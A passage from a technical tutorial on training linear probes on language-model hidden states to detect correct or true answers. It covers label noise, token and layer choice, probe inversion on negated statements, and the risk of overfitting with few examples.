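measured AUC = 0.5 + (AUC − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

| Labels flipped | Perfect probe | Probe with a true AUC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.815 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.745 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.64 |

With 15% errors, even a perfect probe can't be expected to score an AUC above 0.85. The loss is greater when one class is rare. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves a general result in which π − π′ replaces 1 − 2e. π is the share of responses labelled positive that really are positive, and π′ is the share of those labelled negative that really are positive. If only 10% of responses show a behaviour and 15% of labels flip, most positive labels are wrong. Then π is 0.39, π′ is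 0.02, and a true AUC of 0.85 is measured as 0.63.

Random label errors are unlikely to explain a complete collapse. Sadasivan's probe fell from 0.683 to 0.516 on new prompts. With balanced classes, about 46% of the new labels would have to be wrong for random errors alone to cause that fall, even if every label in the first batch was right.

Labelling errors that correlate with surface features of the text can raise the probe's score instead. Suppose there are 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, half of each group short and half long, and the labeller wrongly rejects 30% of the long correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of the short incorrect ones. The overall error rate is again 15%. Short answers now make up 65% of those labelled correct and 35% of those labelled incorrect. A probe that uses only length therefore has an AUC of 0.65 on these labels, although its AUC on the true labels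 is 0.5. Cross-validation wouldn't expose this, because the same labeller marked every fold. Labels from a keyword rule are an extreme case, since the visible text determines them completely.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues found this problem in common benchmarks (*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, 2025). They compared eight ways of predicting whether an answer is correct, including logistic probes on its final token, using seven ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect. Answer length alone was a competitive predictor when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity with a reference answer, but it ranked last when another language model judged the answers. The language models' labels also agreed best with those of human annotators, who checked 450 answers.

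A judge model can make the same errors as the model under study. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers, then had a Google system with web search regrade all 784. The two sets of grades agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Under the new labels, the probes for both refusal and correctness still beat a classifier given only the question's words.

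## Choosing the token: what the end of a response does and does not carry

Once the answers have labels, researchers have to choose which token's hidden state to give the probe, and most choose the last token's. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) raised a probe's AUC by as much as 0.18 when they used a different token from the same responses.

### What the final position is for

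A model uses the hidden state at each position to predict the next token. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the token after "Canberra" is probably a full stop. The token after the full stop is either the first word of another sentence or the stop token that ends the response, so the hidden state at the full stop has to contain whatever helps the model choose between them. Later positions also use hidden states from the middle of a response through attention, but few or no later positions remain at the end.

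"Final token" can mean either the full stop or the stop token, which have different functions. In a chat, the stop token is usually followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, whether the answer was right or wrong. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments, the AUC at the last generated token and at the one before it differed by up to 0.06, and neither was consistently higher.

The argument for reading the final token is that attention there covers the whole response. If a model writes "Sydney" and then "Sorry, I meant Canberra", a probe that reads only "Sydney" can't detect the correction.

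The final hidden state can draw on the whole answer without encoding whether the answer is correct. Kazei's argument about refusal implies that this state must encode whether the model is about to stop, but must encode correctness only if correctness affects what comes next. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran that is consistent with this account. Models answered a question, reported their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. In Google's Gemma models, a hidden state after the answer encoded that decision. Across several models, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

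Finished responses also have much the same continuation, so their final hidden states are likely to be similar. What they share doesn't affect a linear probe's AUC, because it shifts every score equally, but the remaining differences may reflect length, topic and phrasing more than correctness. Probes that fail on new prompts may have learned the style in which responses end.

### Reading the answer itself

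Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, which included trivia, maths problems, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. They left out refusals and let the models write freely, whereas many earlier studies had pushed models towards very short answers.

Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. In a response that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city, the exact answer is "Hartford". For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they used simple rules to find the one the model gave. For open questions, a program first searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, Mistral-7B-Instruct had up to five attempts to copy out the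 short answer, and the program checked that the result appeared in the response. They dropped responses in which this failed, since the lack of a short answer could otherwise have become a clue that the response was wrong.

They trained a logistic regression probe at each of several tokens and used validation data to choose the best layer for each token. The probes read the output of a layer's feed-forward part instead of the residual stream, a choice that made no significant difference in preliminary tests. The table gives AUCs for the two instruction-tuned models on three datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect which person a model takes a pronoun to refer to.

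| Model and dataset | End of question | Last generated token | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token was best in all six cases, though for Llama on TriviaQA the advantage was only 0.02. Orgad and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly all the other models and datasets. The AUC was high just after the question, fell as the model wrote, peaked at the answer, and rose again towards the end without regaining the peak. The token just after the answer did about as well as the answer's last token.

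The column for the end of the question is a useful control. The model has written nothing at that point, so a probe there can only estimate how likely the model is to get such a question right. With Mistral on TriviaQA, that probe had a higher AUC (0.76) than the one at the last generated token (0.71). A final-token probe with an AUC in the 0.70s may therefore have learned only which questions are hard.

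The probe at the exact answer token detects something about the answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe pick one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model had shown no preference for the right answer. Since all 30 answers were to the same question, a probe that measured only the question's difficulty couldn't have helped.

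Errors that the model made consistently were harder to recognise. Orgad and colleagues trained separate probes to predict how the model would behave over the 30 samples. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This agrees with the finding that errors from misleading associations look much like correct recall.

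The program's method of finding answers could have inflated the results. For open questions, it located correct answers by matching the reference, but it relied on Mistral to pick out the words of most wrong ones. If Mistral tended to copy out slightly longer or shorter phrases, the probe would have read systematically different tokens in the two classes. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* avoids this by having GPT-4o locate the short answer in every response, right or wrong, and a manual check found its choices 96.6% accurate. Linear probes at those tokens had AUCs from 0.70 to 0.94 on six base models and four question sets, so exact answer tokens are still informative when the search doesn't use the labels. But without a comparable figure for the final token, this doesn't show how much of Orgad and colleagues' gain would remain.

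The method also requires a response with a short answer, such as a reply to "What is the capital of Connecticut?" It doesn't suit essays, or probe targets such as hedging, which can depend on wording anywhere in the response.

### A better token did not make probes transfer

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. For each test dataset, they used the token and layer that worked best there. They replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so an inverted probe at 0.3 counts as 0.7. This is a reasonable way to test whether two tasks have a related direction, but it overstates how useful the probe would be in practice.

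Most of the resulting AUC values were above 0.5. Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUC of a much simpler predictor, the lowest of the model's output scores for the exact answer tokens, and found that the probes rarely had any advantage over it. The exceptions were mostly transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions, or pronoun resolution and other common-sense tasks. Some results had no obvious explanation, including transfer from TriviaQA to Math that didn't work as well in reverse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness.

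The test already used the most favourable token, so reading the final token can't be the main reason that probes fail on other tasks. Choosing a better token can improve a probe within a task without making it work on others.

### When the model keeps writing

In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that finding the exact answer in a response requires the correct answer, which nobody has when the detector is in use. This overstates the problem, because GPT-4o can locate an answer without knowing whether it is right, though running a second model takes extra computation. They propose reading the last token of the first sentence instead, which a simple rule can find by searching for the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal, an abbreviation or an initial.

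They tested this on five question-answering datasets, with prompts that asked for brief answers and a limit of 30 tokens. Their classifier was a small neural network instead of a linear probe. The table gives its average AUC at each position, together with results for predictive entropy, a measure of uncertainty that uses the model's output probabilities over several sampled answers and no hidden states:

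| Method and model | Whole response | First sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Classifier, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Predictive entropy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.582 | 0.764 |
| Predictive entropy, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.674 | 0.756 |

Mistral usually stopped by itself after one sentence, so the two positions were often the same or close together. Llama often continued until it reached the limit. When asked where in Missouri a radio station was, it named the Ozark Mountains, repeated this in a full sentence, and began the same sentence again before the limit cut it off at the word "of". The model uses the hidden state at "of" to predict the next word of the unfinished sentence. In another example, Llama began with "No" but concluded that the answer was yes.

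Wang and colleagues call this end-of-sequence noise. They also measured how far apart correct and incorrect answers were, relative to the spread within each group. On Llama, this ratio was roughly 8 to 21 times as large at the end of the first sentence as at the last token, depending on the dataset.

Their result is weaker evidence about finished responses than the size of the gain suggests. In many of Llama's answers, the "last token" was just the point where the response hit the length limit. Cutting responses to the first sentence also helped predictive entropy, which doesn't use any particular token's hidden state, so some of the benefit came from discarding rambling text. Anyone who builds a final-token probe should therefore record whether each response ended by itself or hit the limit, because the two kinds of final token are not comparable. The first-sentence rule can also fail when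 a model reasons before it answers, because the first sentence may not contain the answer.

### Averaging over the whole response

Mean pooling averages the hidden states across a response instead of using a single token's. Whether this helps depends on how the signal is spread across tokens. Suppose a response has T tokens, the noise is independent across tokens, and correct and incorrect answers differ at only one token, by d standard deviations along the probe direction. Averaging divides the difference by T but the noise by only √T, so the separation falls from d to d/√T. If instead every token shows the same difference d, averaging preserves the difference while still dividing the noise by √T, so the separation rises to d√T.

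For T = 25, the formula for the AUC gives:

| Where correct and incorrect answers differ | AUC at one informative token | AUC after mean pooling |
|---|---|---|
| One token, by 2.33 standard deviations | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Every token, by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The hidden states of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real gain from pooling a widespread signal would be smaller.

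Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, found that mean pooling had a clear advantage when the signal could be anywhere in the response. They studied systems that retrieve documents and ask a model to answer from them. A response was labeled positive if any part of it, even one detail, lacked support in the documents. The hidden states came from an "observer", a separate model that read the documents, question and finished response but generated no text.

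They compared positions by cross-validation on 5,000 responses, using the best layer for each position:

| Observer | Mean pooling | Second-last token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.733 | 0.632 | 0.524 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.655 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.803 | 0.703 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.785 | 0.685 | 0.523 |

Mean pooling also beat single positions in all 28 combinations of observer and layer, by at least 0.070. The second-last token carried some signal, but relying on it alone lowered Rathmayr and colleagues' AUC by a tenth or more.

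The last prompt token did far worse here than the end of the question did for Orgad and colleagues. The most likely reason is that they probed the model that was about to answer, whose hidden state could help predict whether it would answer correctly. An observer's hidden state before the response has no such connection to the model that wrote the response. For the same reason, the advantage of pooling in an observer may not carry over to a model judging its own one-word answers. Predicting whether a document supports a response is also different from predicting whether the response is true, because a response can faithfully repeat a false document.

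### A direction that means "there is an answer here"

The final position can also mislead a researcher who looks for a consistent direction there. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of computing such a direction from about 50 labelled questions. Both use the model's hidden state at the final token of a question followed by a candidate answer. One averages the difference between the states for the correct answer and an empty answer. The other, called contrastive, averages the difference between the states for the correct answer and the wrong ones.

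Armstrong and colleagues have since reversed the paper's main conclusion. The first version reported that the contrastive direction chose answers up to 32 percentage points more accurately than the model's own probabilities on factual tests. In a later version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, they tested 12 models instead of five, and the direction did worse than the model's own output in all 36 comparisons on knowledge questions. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The accuracies below come from the first version, so they can be used to compare the two directions but not to judge whether hidden states are more accurate than the output. The later abstract neither repeats nor withdraws the comparison between the two directions.

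On multiple-choice science questions, the results were:

| Model | Correct minus empty | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The direction from "empty" to "correct" was by far more consistent than the contrastive one. Armstrong and colleagues divided the length of the average difference by its typical spread across questions, which gave 27 to 49 for this direction and 8 to 10 for the contrastive one. But in two of the three models, the more consistent direction was barely better at picking the right answer than guessing among the four options, which gives 25%. These figures are better explained by Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that the direction encodes "answer-ness", the change that occurs when any answer follows the question. The figures don't support their other description of the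 direction, as anti-correlated with the right choice.

A probe built from the average difference between correct and empty answers can be poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose that adding any answer moves the final hidden state by a vector a of length 10, and that a correct answer moves it by a further vector c of length 1, at right angles to a. The average difference between correct and empty answers is then a + c, which points in almost the same direction as a. Since every answer includes a, only c separates correct answers from wrong ones, and along a + c that separation is only 1/√101, about a tenth of the length of c. If the noise is the same in every direction and a probe along c would have an AUC of 0.95, a probe along a + c has an AUC of 0.57. Taking the average difference between correct and wrong answers instead removes a and leaves c.

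The result at layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B doesn't fit this account. The two directions were almost identical there, with a cosine of 0.99, and the correct-minus-empty direction did slightly better, at 58.0% against 53.2%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't separate the presence of an answer from its correctness at that layer, but they don't test this.

If the negative examples in a training set are unfinished responses, refusals or empty outputs, a final-token probe can score well by detecting whether an answer is present. Its AUC would then drop on a batch in which every response contains an answer. Negative examples should therefore be wrong answers in the same format as the right ones.

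### Where the last token does well

For short texts, the last token can be the best place to probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, each followed by one true or false answer that the models read but did not generate. On held-out questions, directions computed from the last token had AUCs of 0.957 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.957 with Qwen3.5-9B and 0.969 with Gemma-3-12B.

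Mean pooling over the answer, with a direction recomputed from the averaged states, was worse by 0.007 to 0.016, a statistically significant difference in two of the three models. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score was worse by 0.05 to 0.10. But Sadeghi and Becker applied the last token's direction to all the other tokens, so this drop may only reflect that the direction is specific to the position where they computed it. A probe trained at the final token therefore shouldn't be moved to another position without retraining.

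Sadeghi and Becker also used the three methods to predict the sentiment of customer reviews, taking up to the first 120 words of each. The last token gave AUCs of 0.968 to 0.983. Mean pooling was slightly better in all three models, but the differences were not significant.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* tests how a probe's predictions change in 12 models when later tokens can no longer attend to the key words of the question. The predictions changed a great deal for some responses and hardly at all for others. This pattern was the same whether the probe read the final token, the last exact answer token or the token just before the answer.

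So the final token seems to receive the same two kinds of signal as the answer does. This doesn't show that it receives them as strongly, and the paper uses exact answer tokens for its main analysis because earlier work found them the most informative. The pattern also appears at the token just before the answer, which is surprising because the model hasn't yet written the answer. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect the question, or the model's readiness to answer it, rather than whether the answer is correct. The paper also sorts responses into the two groups by whether the prediction flipped, which guarantees some difference between them.

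In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, probes at the stop token also work within a single task, so the final position can carry a usable signal, at least under the conditions in which the probe was trained.

### Is length the reason?

A natural explanation for these results is that the last token works when it is the answer or ends a short statement, and weakens in long responses. The AUCs fit this only in part:

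| Source | What the probe reads | At or near the end | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Short answers | 0.957–0.969 | 0.941–0.956 (mean pooling) |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Sentiment of reviews, up to 120 words | 0.968–0.983 | 0.983–0.991 (mean pooling) |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral's answers, mostly one sentence | 0.853 | 0.869 (end of first sentence) |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama's answers, often cut off at 30 tokens | 0.725 | 0.875 (end of first sentence) |
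| Orgad and colleagues | Freely written answers | 0.71–0.86 | 0.83–0.95 (exact answer) |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Responses based on documents | 0.632–0.703 | 0.733–0.803 (mean pooling) |

Length alone can't explain why probes on the last token did badly on Llama's answers but very well on the reviews. The answers were at most 30 tokens long, and the reviews were often much longer.

A better explanation may be that the last token carries a property when that property still matters for predicting the next words. A review cut off after 120 words often stops partway through, and its sentiment affects how it will continue. Sentiment also tends to show in many places in a review, any of which can influence the last token's hidden state. A short answer's correctness may still affect the token right after it, but it matters much less once the model has moved on to describing the city's architecture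 or has started repeating itself. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that the token just after the answer was nearly as informative as the answer.

The table can't settle the question, because the studies differ in their models, targets and classifiers, and none of these comparisons varies only length. A direct test would start with a set of short answers and train one probe at the answer and another at the final token. The researcher would then append the same neutral sentences to every response and train a new probe at the new final token. Because of causal attention, the added text can't change the hidden states at the answer, so the probe there would keep the same AUC.

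If the AUC at the final token fell steadily as the added text got longer, distance from the answer would be the likely cause. If it fell when the added text changed the subject but not when it continued discussing the answer, relevance to the next words would be the better explanation. If it didn't fall at all, the probe's weaker performance at the final token of long responses would have to come from the responses themselves, for example because questions that draw long answers are harder to judge.

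## Choosing the layer and the prompt template

The final token has a separate hidden state after each layer, so a probe on Llama-3.1-8B can be placed at any of 32 layers. These hidden states also depend on the prompt template, the fixed wording around each statement or question. A probe at a poorly chosen layer can score almost perfectly on the task it was trained on and still rank false sentences above true ones when the sentences are of a slightly different kind.

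### Why the last layer is a poor default

The last layer may not be the best one to probe, even though its hidden state reflects all of the model's computation. The model only rescales that state and multiplies it by a large matrix to score the possible next tokens, and those scores are often much the same after a true sentence as after a false one.

Based on experiments that deleted and swapped layers, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that models work in stages. In one stage, the model builds features of the text, and probes become much more accurate. Later layers turn those features into predictions, and the last layers remove features that would only add noise to the choice of token. Truth could be one of the features these last layers weaken.

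Probing results agree, though using the last layer often loses little. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task tested, by 2% to 16% on average. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes at the last token of true and false answers that were supplied to three models rather than generated by them. On the three natural-language datasets, the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 19 or 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The AUC rose through the early layers, levelled off, and dipped slightly near the output. The middle isn't always best. In *DRIFT* (2026), detection peaked around layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B but around layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B.

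All of Aiersilan's tests used the same dataset for training and testing, so they can't show whether two layers with equally good scores carry the same information.

### Nine tasks, probed at every layer

Poulis and colleagues looked at this directly. They trained a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma. The models read statements ending in a full stop, and the probe used the hidden state at that full stop. Each of the nine tasks had 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, with 70% for training and the rest for testing. The last column gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, their main model:

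| Task | Example (some shortened) | Layers where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | The city of Paris is in France | Early to middle |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle |
| Two-city count | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle |
| Five-city count | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late |
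| Six-city count | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | Late |
| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| Two-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

This order makes sense because a model can't represent whether an equation is correct before it has worked out the result. The two-city count behaves like the simple facts, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. No single layer is best for all nine tasks.

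### How a near-perfect probe inverts

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain facts were almost perfect on held-out plain facts from layer 4 onwards. When Poulis and colleagues applied them to negated facts, the AUC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every true sentence below nearly every false one. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers ranked negated facts correctly. Testing only on plain facts would not have revealed that the layer 5 probe inverts and the layer 16 probe does not, because both had excellent scores on those facts.

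A likely explanation is that the early layers mainly represent whether the city and the country belong together:

| Sentence | City and country match? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

A probe can score perfectly on the plain sentences by detecting a match, because those sentences are true exactly when there is a match. The same probe mislabels every negated sentence, because negation reverses that relationship.

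Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, express this as a formula. They approximate the hidden state at the full stop as

h ≈ μ + τg + τkm

Here μ is the average hidden state for the set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and k is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector m is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, which points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. In the city statements, τk is +1 exactly when the city and country match, so we can read m as a "match" direction.

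The difference δ between the true and false averages is therefore 2(g + m) for plain sentences and 2(g − m) for negated ones. Suppose a probe trained on plain sentences has the direction w = g + m. On negated sentences,

w·δ = 2(g + m)·(g − m) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖m‖²)

The sign depends only on which vector is longer. If m is longer, the probe ranks negated sentences in reverse. If g is longer, it ranks them correctly, and if the two are equally long, its AUC on them is 0.5. Logistic regression won't find exactly this w, so the formula is only approximate.

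Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layer | General direction (g) | Polarity-sensitive direction (m) | Formula's prediction for negated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | Inversion |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Near chance |
| 16 | the larger share | the smaller share, and falling | Correct ranking |

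The predictions match the inversion in layers 4 to 10 and the recovery in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues aren't quite right that the early probes capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a sentence is plain or negated. A probe that detected only the word "not" would have an AUC of 0.5 on plain facts, because none of them contains it.

### Why the middle layers recover

Training an early-layer probe on sentences with and without "not" may not be enough. Suppose the hidden state holds "match" and "not" as two separate features, and a linear probe adds a to the score for a match and b for a "not". True sentences score a or b because they have exactly one of the features, while false sentences have both or neither and score a + b or 0. The two pairs of scores have the same average, and the AUC is 0.5 for any a and b. A linear probe can detect truth in both kinds of sentence only after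 the model has combined the two features.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced when this combination happens in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with a version without the negation. By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect the negation almost perfectly from the hidden state at "amphibian". The combined meaning reached the last token in much later layers. When they blocked the last token from attending to earlier words in layers around 14, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply. In more than 80% of examples, the attention output at the last token in the middle layers favoured words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas".

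In these prompts the model had to fill in a missing word, not judge whether a statement was true, but the timing fits. At layer 7, the "not" has reached the phrase it modifies, but their combined effect has not yet reached the final token, where the probe is.

### Earlier failures on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann had found the problem in 2023. They trained small neural networks on plain statements from several topics, using hidden states from a 60-layer LLaMA model at the word before the full stop. Then they tested them on a topic the networks had not seen, with and without negation. The ranges cover layers 52, 56 and 60:

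| Accuracy | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after wider training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The wider training added the plain statements on the tested topic and negated statements on the other topic. This raised most results only slightly above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

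All three layers were late, so the early-layer explanation doesn't explain these results. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to the model rather than the probe, suggesting that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.

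Their test for transfer was lenient, since any AUC above 0.5 counted as success. They probed one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. Some of the failures in that model may therefore be due to the choice of layer, and the same probes might have transferred on more topics a few layers later.

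Bürger and colleagues also used layer 12 of a Llama 3 model, and found that training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements largely solved the problem. Ordinary logistic regression trained this way was 94.5% accurate on topics absent from the training data, about the same as their own method (93.9%), which fits g separately. They found the same two directions in LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B and called the structure universal. Poulis and colleagues argue that the structure is only a stage in the computation, since m fades in later layers. Their layer-by-layer measurements support this for Llama-3.1-8B. Bürger and colleagues analysed only one layer in each of the other models, so their results can't rule out the same fading there.

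### Asking the model whether a statement is correct

Most of these experiments gave the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the final colon. For plain, negated and joined facts, the new probe directions were almost at right angles to those trained on bare statements. Probes trained with different wordings of the question had similar directions.

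Control experiments showed which part of the template mattered. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. With the question but without "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. After "Answer:", the next token should be a verdict, so the hidden state there has to help the model choose one. But part of the change had nothing to do with judging truth. Replacing the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." while keeping "Answer:" also moved the directions away from the originals, though less far.

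Probes trained on bare statements often did worse when the question was present. Their AUC dropped sharply at some layers for plain and negated facts, and the drop was consistently large for the counting tasks. The drop was smaller for arithmetic.

Asking the question improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step arithmetic had a mean AUC of 0.96 on the three simple fact tasks with bare statements and 1.00 with a question. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with a question. The nonsense sentence didn't have this effect, so asking for a judgement probably brings the directions for different tasks closer together. In the Gemma models, however, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on counting. The question also sometimes delayed the layer at which truth became readable or lowered the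 best AUC.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer that a model had written to a trivia question. They then trained probes at that word to predict whether the verdict was right. They balanced the verdicts across correct and wrong answers, so a probe can't score above chance by detecting only the answer's length or style. Whether the verdict is right depends on both the added word and the answer's correctness, so the model has to combine the two before a linear probe can use them. The best linear probes had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on held-out questions, and small neural networks had 0.69 to 0.76.

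When Bhandari and colleagues applied these probes to the end of the answer, with no verdict added, the neural network probe still worked on Gemma-2-2b. On Llama-3.2-3B, transfer was near chance, and on Qwen2.5-3B, no probe was significantly better than chance. If the template changes between training and use, the researcher should retrain the probe and compare the layers again.

### When the task gets harder

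Even in a late layer, a direction that works for negated statements may not work for harder ones. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain facts transferred well to negated and joined facts but much less well to the five- and six-city counts. A probe trained on the two-city count, a harder task than plain facts, still had an AUC of only 0.57 on the five-city count, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city count itself.

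The second probe scored 0.82, so the model's hidden states held information about whether a five-city count was correct, in a form that a linear probe could read. Without that information, the second probe would have scored about 0.5, as the first did. The first probe's direction did not capture it. In the AUC formula, the covariance-weighted cosine c between that direction and the best one was at most about 0.19.

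The comparison doesn't prove that the second probe detected truth. Poulis and colleagues note that their probes may have learned other features that correlate with the labels in one task, and that harder statements are also longer. They also didn't check whether the model itself could answer the counting questions. They did find that probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect for two cities, did worse for three, and did only slightly worse again for four or five. The model may have to count when there are three cities, whereas two need only two separate checks.

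The arithmetic results show why the second probe is necessary. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic, which looks like the same failure, but with the prompt "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on three-step arithmetic scored only 0.59 on its own task. The model may not have computed whether the equation was correct, or the hidden state may hold the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. The limits on harder counting tasks appeared in all four models, but the largest has 9 billion parameters, and much larger models could behave differently.

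### Choosing a layer in practice

The basic procedure is to fix the token and the template, train a probe at every layer, and choose the layer using only the training data, because choosing it by test score inflates that score. Bhandari and colleagues chose each layer on separate validation questions from one dataset and kept it for every later test. Averaging over all layers avoids the choice. *HalluTracer* (2026) compared this average with the best layer in each training fold, and the average had the higher AUC in all 18 conditions, by 0.55 to 5.15 percentage points. But the average includes the early layers, so it could reproduce some of their errors on negated sentences.

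A negated copy of the dataset can distinguish a layer that represents truth from one that represents matching, which validation data made up only of plain statements can't do. The researcher inserts "not" into each statement, reverses its label, and scores the probe from every layer on the negated copy. Once the researcher has used this copy to choose the layer, it is no longer an independent test, so the researcher should hold out at least one topic from the whole process, in both its plain and negated forms.

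The AUCs for plain and negated statements should be reported separately, because a combined AUC can hide an inversion. Suppose a probe gives every statement one of two scores, ranking plain statements perfectly and negated ones exactly backwards. Half the true statements then get the high score and half get the low one, and the false statements split the same way. The combined AUC is 0.5, the same as if the scores were random.

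To test how a probe handles negation in a model's own answers, the researcher first has to turn each answer into a full sentence and its negation. If the model answered "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, it would then read "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is not Sydney". If the probe ranks true sentences above false ones without "not" but below them with "not", it has probably learned to detect whether the subject and answer match. If it fails on both versions, the cause may be the change from an answer to a full sentence, so the test provides little evidence about negation.

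## Fitting and cross-validating with few examples

After choosing the token, the template and a set of candidate layers, the researcher fits the probe. Labels take work to produce, so datasets are often small. Sadasivan's cross-validation AUC of 0.683, for example, came from 100 answers. A hidden state usually has thousands of entries, so a linear probe trained on so few answers can fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

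### Why the training data always separate

In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points no matter how they are labeled, unless the points lie on one line. It can fail with four points, for example when they are the corners of a square and only opposite corners share a label. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 points, except in exact coincidences such as two identical points with different labels. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so a probe can separate 4,097 responses even if their labels are arbitrary.

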